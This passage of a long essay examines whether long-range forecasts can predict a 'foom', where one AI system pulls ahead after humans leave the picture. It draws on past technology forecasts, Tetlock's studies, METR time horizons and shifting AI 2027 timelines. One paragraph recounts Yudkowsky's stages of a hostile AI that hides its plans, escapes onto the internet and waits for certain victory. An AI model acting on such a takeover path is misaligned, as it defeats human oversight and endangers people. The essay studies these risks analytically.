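All these measurements come from laboratories that humans run, and nearly all concern one approach to AI, training large neural networks. They can help us judge whether self-improvement is about to take off while people are still in charge, but they are a much weaker guide to what happens afterwards, because the quantities that determine r would probably change. Copies of one AI might coordinate better than human researchers, which would raise λ, or they might all try the same ideas, which would lower it. As AI approaches physical limits, β must rise until r falls below 1, though Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Their 17-month calculation requires about a 360-fold gain in efficiency.

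A new way of building AI could also have a different r. The central estimates vary from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, so the r of a new method could be above or below 1. Experiments might be less of a bottleneck too, because a machine civilisation could keep building more computers to run them.

We also can't tell from estimates of r whether one developer would leave the others behind. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 study that found that openly available AI models were about four months behind the best private ones. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a follower four months behind is a little more than half as efficient as the leader. If the lag stayed at four months throughout Chan and colleagues' 17-month acceleration, the leader would be about 18 times as efficient as the follower by the end. That would be a very large lead over any one rival, but not enough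 to outweigh 100 rivals that each had the same resources as the leader.

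## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Measurements of today's AI research can support forecasts a few years ahead. But a foom after humans have left the picture could be decades or millennia away, so predicting one or ruling one out requires a very long-range forecast. For generations, people have published predictions about distant technology, and several researchers have checked how many came true.

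While working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser tried to learn from that history how far to trust forecasts that look at least ten years ahead. He reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he had learned very little, mainly because old forecasts are hard to grade.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Many forecasts are too vague to judge as right or wrong. In 1964, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Depending on how that phrase is read, a chess computer might qualify, or no machine from 2000 might. Others predicted in 1964 that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether wide access means thousands of users, millions or billions.

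Exact numbers make forecasts easier to grade, but a grader still has to decide how close is close enough. A 1972 forecast put the carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3 per cent too high, but it overestimated the rise since 1972 by about a quarter. Sometimes the data needed to check a forecast don't exist. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the graders found two sources that disagreed, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

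Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but overconfident if they claimed 90 per cent. Words such as "likely" don't show how sure they were.

We also usually can't tell how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can get a high score by predicting the obvious, so a fair test has to compare the forecasts with something else, such as the guesses of educated outsiders at the time or a simple extension of the existing trend. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term forecasts did worse than random guessing, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of random guessing convincing. A random guess on a yes-or-no question has a one-in-two chance of being right, but nobody knows how likely a random guesser in 1964 was to think of video calls.

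Optimists about long-range forecasting tend to get round these problems by listing predictions that look brilliant in hindsight, and pessimists by listing embarrassing ones. Few of the original forecasters planned to check their own results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who wrote or funded even the most famous studies ever did.

He commissioned a new study from Fye's team to fill the gap. The team treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and so judged some forecasts strangely. In its notes on the study, Open Philanthropy advises readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

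### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included a famous list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list was specific enough to grade, and in 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

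About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. The wording is ambiguous, but their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports his reading. They gave those innovations odds between five to one against and five to one on, or about 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83 per cent likely.

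Such overconfidence worsens a forecaster's Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Someone who gives 90 per cent to each of 100 events, of which 45 happen, scores 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent every time.

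### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, wanted a test that did not favour people already famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. Arb searched only their non-fiction, covering about a third of it in 475 files of essays, books and interviews. It marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time.

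In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The table leaves out the ambiguous ones.

| Writer | All predictions | About technology alone | Difficult | Difficult, about technology alone, with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
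| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He concludes that the three were mediocre as a group but far from clueless, although they seem to have put very little effort into their predictions.

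The three men got 171 of 389 clear predictions right, or 44 per cent. Another 69 were ambiguous or near misses. Counting all of those as wrong lowers the share to 37 per cent, and counting them all as right raises it to 52 per cent. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave each one the average horizon of its author's dated predictions.

The difficulty ratings are also doubtful. Asimov and Clarke were right slightly more often on difficult predictions than on their predictions overall, when one would expect the opposite. This could easily be chance, since there were only 21 and 24 difficult predictions, but graders who know how things turned out may also misjudge what seemed surprising in 1960.

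### Why graders disagree

Graders disagree about how accurate Ray Kurzweil's predictions have been. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with an accuracy of 86 per cent, but a sceptical blogger who checked the list of predictions Diamandis had cited put the figure at 7 per cent. Karnofsky describes two larger assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Roughly as many of the predictions about 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. False predictions about 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

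The spread comes partly from grading different predictions, but the first two figures are for the same list. The scores also depend heavily on whether the grader gives credit for a technology that exists but hardly anyone uses, or for one that arrived two years late. Diamandis counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" although they were off by a year or two. Arb marked one of Heinlein's 1949 predictions wrong on the assumption that he meant mass space travel, and a critic replied that nothing in the text required that reading.

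The same blogger graded other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found similarly poor results. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent, and the highest scorer, Patrick Dixon, got 10 per cent. Several others made predictions too vague to grade. For contrast, the blogger also graded some people remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 per cent, and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims.

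Caplan's score shows that a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The comparison between the two groups is also weak, because the blogger chose the better forecasters from memory. Still, it suggests that the poor forecasters failed because they applied a few big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to every subject and didn't study their past mistakes. The better ones knew a great deal about the particular technology. If that is right, it should worry people on every side of the foom debate, since most of their forecasts also rest on a few general ideas about growth, competition or intelligence.

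Karnofsky's verdict is milder partly because he asks a different question: whether thoughtful people can make non-obvious predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right. A hit rate of 40 to 50 per cent is good enough for this, because an event with even odds of transforming the world deserves attention. He treats overconfidence as a separate fault, which forecasters can reduce by practising with probabilities. The same hit rate is much less useful to someone who needs to know which particular predictions to trust.

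### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Political forecasting provides a cleaner test, because some of its forecasters gave probabilities for questions with clear answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious things and lucky hits, though his later results soften that claim.

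Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The table gives Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

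| Who or what made the forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| A rule that gives every case the true average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| A rule that always predicts no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Both groups beat the simple rules, even though the rule in the third row uses an average that nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, the specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the cases where a country declared itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and 9 per cent to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

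Some people had foresight about some things 25 years ahead, and Tetlock and colleagues are careful to claim no more than that. They deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they admit that they posed easy questions in a calm period. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The 42 nuclear questions had only five positive answers at 25 years, all from three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006.

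The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question closer to foom because such a catastrophe had almost no precedent. The nuclear specialists said 5 per cent within 10 years and 11 per cent within 25, while the others said 13 and 18 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened in the first ten years, they would have scored worse than the others because they had given it a lower probability. We can't tell from one run of history whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

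The two groups' answers converged at longer horizons, at about 30 per cent within 50 years and 40 per cent within 100. Their accuracy over 25 years therefore doesn't help in choosing between them, and the final results won't be known until 2047 and 2097.

Forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. A constant 20 per cent chance in each five-year period comes to 67 per cent over 25 years, but most forecasters whose first estimate was 10 per cent or more raised their later estimates too little. People who judge the chance of an eventual foom by instinct may make the same mistake.

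### Forecasts of AI progress

The record on AI is much shorter. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded their answers to 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well.

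Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains. The next table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results that language models achieved on three tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
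| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The three results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised the scores on all three tests. One mistake about the pace of AI could explain all three errors, so they are closer to a single bad forecast than to three. Treating the results as independent would give a 2.3 per cent chance of all three happening on the experts' figures, and about 0.13 per cent on the superforecasters' figures, which would exaggerate how badly the superforecasters did.

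The superforecasters' poor showing is still informative because they had forecast well before. In Tetlock's earlier Good Judgment Project, whose results Open Philanthropy describes, superforecasters did much better than chance about a year before questions closed, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Most of those questions were about politics, where expecting little change usually works, and that habit may have hurt the superforecasters on AI.

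Kahn and Wiener, Heinlein and Kurzweil made the opposite mistake and expected too much too soon, so we can't correct a forecast about distant AI just by moving its date in one direction. The tests of AI forecasts cover at most three years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey that looked only one year ahead. Most longer forecasts, including those of when AI will match humans at everything, remain unsettled.

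### How many forecasts a fair test needs

Suppose we want to know whether a forecaster has any skill at yes-or-no questions where a guess is right half the time. If the forecaster is really right 70 per cent of the time, how many questions would it take to show this? The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a guesser for someone whose accuracy differs from 50 per cent, and requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting real skill. These two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations. The number of questions is then:

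n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

On 47 questions, a guesser averages between 23 and 24 correct answers, and the skilled forecaster averages about 33. A score of 31 or more is enough to tell them apart, and the skilled forecaster reaches it about four times in five. Detecting a smaller amount of skill takes far more questions.

| Forecaster's true accuracy | Questions needed |
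|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If they instead come in groups of five on related subjects, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group, the test needs about three times as many questions, or 141, because each group provides much less information than five independent questions. Long-range forecasts are often related in this way. For example, if cheap spaceflight fails to arrive, dozens of predictions about Moon bases and factories in orbit will also fail.

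Arb found far more than 47 predictions at horizons of 30 years or more, but only 18 of the clear results in its table met the strictest standard of being difficult, dated and purely about technology. All 18 came from three men, none had a probability attached, and nobody knows how often a guesser would have got them right. Forecasters have given probabilities for horizons of 50 years or more in the 1997 question about nuclear war and in the 2022 tournament, which also asked about catastrophe and human extinction by 2100, but those questions are still open. So none of these studies has close to 47 independent, settled forecasts with probabilities at horizons of 50 years or more. Without them, we can't show whether people have skill at that range.

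### Past the end of the record

In Tetlock's nuclear forecasts, the non-specialists' average Brier score started at about 0.03 and got worse by 0.002 for each year added to the forecast horizon. If it kept worsening at that rate, it would reach 0.25 after 110 years, which is the score someone would get by always saying 50 per cent. Their border forecasts got worse by 0.005 a year and would reach that score after 44 years.

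Neither number is very reliable. The rate of decline for nuclear weapons is so uncertain that the 110 years could as easily be 55, and nobody has checked whether the decline stays linear after year 25. But similar people answered both sets of questions, so the difference between the two numbers suggests that how far ahead people can predict depends on the subject. Kahn and Wiener made the same point in 1967, when they wrote that broad trends are easier to project than unique sequences of events.

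Claims about a late foom vary in the same way. Well-tested physics implies that no computer will exceed the speed of light, and the failures of futurists are little reason to doubt it. The claim that AI systems will still compete with each other in 300 years is about institutions, like the border questions, but its horizon is twelve times the longest that Tetlock tested. The claim that one particular system will break away from the others at a particular time is about a unique event, the kind that forecasters predict worst.

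A forecaster can give probabilities for such claims, but they should be moderate, because even careful people have been wrong about half of what they called very likely over a span of only 33 years. Detailed stories deserve the least confidence. Kahn and Wiener warned that the most plausible of a thousand projections for the next few decades might have less than a one per cent chance of coming true.

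## Why this forecast is harder than most

When Kahn and Wiener wrote about the year 2000, they could assume that its inhabitants would think about as fast and as well as they did, but nobody can assume that about a world run by AI systems. Forecasting a late foom also requires estimating growth rates, which forecasters have trouble doing even for the next five years.

### Small differences in rate

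METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a system completes about half the time. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives several doubling times for the best systems' horizon, depending on the year the data start. The last column extends each rate for five years.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
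|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | about 630 times |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | about 16,000 times |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | about 1.6 million times |

The longest horizon in the update was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. After five years of growth from that level, AI could do tasks that take a person about 1.7 working years if the slowest of these rates held, or more than 4,000 working years if the fastest did.

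An error in the starting level matters far less than an error in the rate, which throws the forecast off by more every year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 170 to 729 minutes, but a fourfold error there shifts the forecast by only about six months at the fastest rate.

The rate also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. With METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. With a revised set of 228 tasks, applied to fewer models, it was 89 days. Over five years, that difference raises the predicted growth from about 110,000-fold to 1.6 million-fold. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

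People who follow these figures closely disagree about which rate to extend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

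### Curves that agree about the past

Even a perfectly measured rate would not show whether the rate will stay the same. Suppose one curve doubles every 89 days. Another takes 89 days for its first doubling, but each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The second curve completes its third doubling only 26 days before the first does, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. By day 890, the first has grown about a thousandfold and the second has become infinite.

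This is an ongoing dispute about METR's data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that people strongly disagree about the extent to which time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that different assumptions about this can lead to vastly different predictions. The three work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had relied on these horizons to predict when AI will automate coding. They acknowledge that nobody knows how long a horizon that would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

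Growth can also slow without much warning. Ord points out that the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. In the standard equation for an S-curve, a quantity that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling grows only 1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling.

The world economy has the longest record anyone has used to study accelerating growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, with random shocks added. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. This corresponds to a growth exponent p of 1.55, which means singular growth. In the model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16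 years, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. His calculation allows for the randomness of history and for imprecise estimates, but not for the equation being wrong, and he found signs that it is. When he fitted the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded the output in over 90 per cent of the simulated histories. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

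*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), a later version of the work, keeps the median of 2047 and compares it with a more conventional expectation that growth will be 2.5 per cent a year or less. From the same 2019 starting point, growth of 2.5 per cent gives about $115 trillion in 2037, while Roodman's fitted curve gives $500 trillion. By the start of 2046, the curve is more than 200 times higher than the 2.5 per cent path.

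Ben Garfinkel thinks the evidence for the steeper curve is weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues that most figures for the premodern economy are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-off rise in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as continuous acceleration.

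Christiano replied that discarding the bad data removes one piece of evidence for acceleration, but the reliable figures since 1500 also show it. He added that a series of separate growth modes has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes, some or all of them already over. But he noted that Hanson's episodes also lead to enormous changes, since a mode that doubles output in days could soon give way to one that doubles it in seconds.

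Coefficient Giving suggests why economic growth accelerated over the long run but has been steady per person in the richest countries for the past 150 years. For most of history, more output meant more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children, which broke this loop. AI systems that do research could restore it. Coefficient Giving considers growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

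Roodman takes the infinity in his model as a sign of instability. When he added exhaustible natural resources to a related model, the explosion turned into a collapse. If he is right, the historical record is a reason to take both extremes seriously, but we can't tell from it which to expect. We also can't tell from it, or from Christiano's test of takeoff speed, whether one AI system would capture the growth.

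### Minds cleverer than the forecaster

The novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially raised intelligence. His editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky named a forecasting problem after Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance, but they could still predict that it would usually win.

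Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves, and you give each a 5 per cent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You are equally uncertain about either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something.

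We may therefore know more about what a clever system will achieve than how it will do so. *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, compares this to evolution, where biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism. The exception is a domain so simple and closed that we already know the best possible play, as in noughts and crosses. Physical limits might eventually make some parts of engineering that simple, but war and negotiation among AI systems are much less likely to become so.

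Under Vingean uncertainty, we can forecast the outcome confidently when one player is far better than its opponent and we know what it wants. In a late foom, the opponents are other advanced AI systems. If Deep Blue plays an identical copy of itself, knowing that both are trying to win doesn't help us predict which will. Similarly, nearly every AI system might have a reason to pull ahead, and nearly every other system would have a reason to stop it. Since they all pursue their goals skilfully, we should expect both the attacks and the defences to be clever.

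AI forecasters could predict their world far better than we can, but they would still face some of this difficulty. A foom would come from a system that had just become more capable than they were, so Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* would apply to them, as it does to an AI that has to trust its own successor.

### One history

Nobody can learn to forecast fooms the way weather forecasters learn, by checking their forecasts against new weather every day. Nobody has seen a foom, and the first might end the competition that made it possible. Humans who forecast the world after human exit may also never find out whether they were right.

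Even a forecaster who knew all the rules might be badly wrong about the timing, because history happens only once and is subject to random shocks. Roodman ran his model 20 times from the same starting point in 10,000 BC, and only the random shocks differed between runs. In one run, economic growth exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not done so by AD 5000.

The effects of small accidents can also grow. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round bumpers. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times and is as large as the bumpers, so no measurement could be precise enough to predict the path any further.

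The effects of other accidents stop growing but never go away. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and you repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls gradually settles, but before the first draw, every final proportion from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The earliest draws influence the result most.

If each owner of chips and energy reinvests what it earns after humans have left the picture, a fire in a chip factory or the wording of one contract might affect the balance of power for centuries. If an early set of rules becomes locked in, an accident in its drafting might last as long as the rules do. A forecaster today would have to predict accidents that a forecaster a century later could look up.

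### How current forecasts have moved

Expectations about AI's next few years can change quickly. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began.

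The dates then moved later. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, reports that the group's December 2025 model took more account of shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent.

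By then their estimates were moving earlier again (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the main event back to 2027.

| Published | Forecast by | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Full coding automation, then superintelligence | During 2027 |
| December 2025 | The group's model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
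| December 2025 | The group's model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly the equivalent for research, measured against a team of the world's best human researchers. The table's rows mix different people and milestones, so it overstates how much any one person changed their mind. But Kokotajlo's date for a single milestone moved by more than a year in about three months.

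The November change depended heavily on one uncertain number. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. METR also estimated that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

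Other forecasters have had similar trouble settling on a date. One who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then corrected this after looking more closely at his numbers, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". More discussion may not produce agreement soon. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *The Crux List*, a long list of open questions about AI risk, that the disagreement doesn't reduce to a few central points, because people differ on many questions that affect one another.

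All these dates concern the automation of AI research while humans still run the laboratories. A late foom would come after that, so its date is subject to all the uncertainty about when automation happens, plus more. But much of this uncertainty is irrelevant to whether a foom will ever happen, since a four-year delay makes little difference to a question with no deadline.

### Endpoints and paths

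Yudkowsky thinks the outcome of AI development is much more certain than the path to it. In his 2021 discussion with Tallinn, he described stages that a hostile AI might go through, such as plotting openly, hiding its plans, escaping onto the internet, and waiting until its chance of victory could hardly rise further. He warned that the stages might come in a different order or not at all. He also admitted that AI had advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had argued in his debate with Hanson, but he did not change his mind about the outcome.

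Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more general claim of this kind. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, a civilisation will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It doesn't specify who will invent what, or when. Physical limits are endpoints too. If chips have about 17 doublings of efficiency left, a forecaster who expects one every two years when they actually come every year will predict the end of progress about 17 years too late, but will still be right about how far it goes.

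Neither the conjecture nor the physical limits imply that some system will foom. The conjecture is about which capabilities a civilisation ends up with, and a thousand AI systems that share every discovery could acquire those capabilities together. The conjecture also makes an exception for civilisations that stop developing technology, and an effective ban on self-improvement might have that effect.

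In the pinball comparison, we can predict where the ball will end up because the table has only one exit. A civilisation might have several possible outcomes after humans are gone. One system could foom, an order established early could permanently prevent fooms, technology could reach its limits while power was still divided, or the civilisation could destroy itself. If several outcomes are possible, which one occurs depends on the events along the way.

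A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that an order able to prevent fooms forms before any foom, and then lasts. Let f be the chance of an eventual foom if no such order forms. The chance that some system ever fooms is then:

P = (1 − q) × f

Someone fully convinced by the argument from unlimited time might set f at 100 per cent. If we can only put q between 20 and 80 per cent, P is then also between 20 and 80 per cent. If f is 60 per cent, P is between 12 and 48 per cent. A forecast about the next million years therefore depends heavily on politics among AI systems in the first few decades or centuries after humans exit, because that is probably when such an order would be easiest to create. Past forecasts suggest that institutions of that kind are among the hardest things to predict.

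A late foom would be an endpoint in Yudkowsky's sense only if every order eventually failed and left enough room for one system to pull ahead. A broader prediction, such as that the civilisation will eventually settle into some stable state, is easier to defend. But that prediction would be true both if one system had foomed and if none ever could.

### Learning from a theory that predicts little

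Christiano complains that people who expect a fast takeoff predict very little about the world before it happens. His example is the yearly revenue that general AI systems will earn before AI makes growth explosive. His own gradual view implies tens of trillions of dollars. The fast view seems to allow almost any amount, so he imagined it giving equal probability to each tenfold step from $10 million, roughly the scale of a ten-person team, to $10 trillion. Each time revenue passes a step without a takeoff, one of the fast view's possibilities is ruled out and the gradual view becomes more likely.

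| Revenue passed without a takeoff | Share of the fast view's range ruled out | Probability of the gradual view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | One third | 60% |
| $100 billion | Two thirds | 75% |
| $1 trillion | Five sixths | 86% |

A critic replied that Christiano had invented this prediction for his opponents. The critic argued that believing some future kind of AI will take off suddenly need not imply anything about the revenue of present systems, which may be a different kind of thing. Similarly, nobody faults the law of conservation of energy for not predicting how fast tritium decays. Christiano answered that the belief does imply something about present systems, because if ordinary AI transformed the world first, the takeoff would not be fast in the sense that matters.

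The critic is right that the even spread is arbitrary. Someone who always expected AI to earn a trillion dollars before a sudden takeoff has no reason to change their mind when it earns a billion. But Christiano's reply also holds, since that person has made a prediction that could fail. Christiano accepts that, until the end, the evidence can only count against the view that a sudden takeoff could come at any time. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end exactly at time 1, and Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment between 0 and 1. Bob's view must become less likely as time passes, even if he is right. If they started with equal odds, the odds at time 0.9 are ten to one in favour of Alice.

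Evidence about a late foom would be lopsided in the same way. Each century without one would count slightly against it, but the only decisive evidence for it might arrive too late for anyone to use. AI revenue would not help much, because it doesn't measure the gaps between AI systems.

Those gaps are measurable now. Someone who expects one system to pull away eventually could predict that the leader's advantage over its closest rivals, measured in doublings of capability, will grow as AI takes over more of the research, while someone who expects shared growth could predict that it will stay level or shrink. Measurements over the next few years would show whether rivals can keep up when research first runs at machine speed, though they would not settle what happens centuries later.
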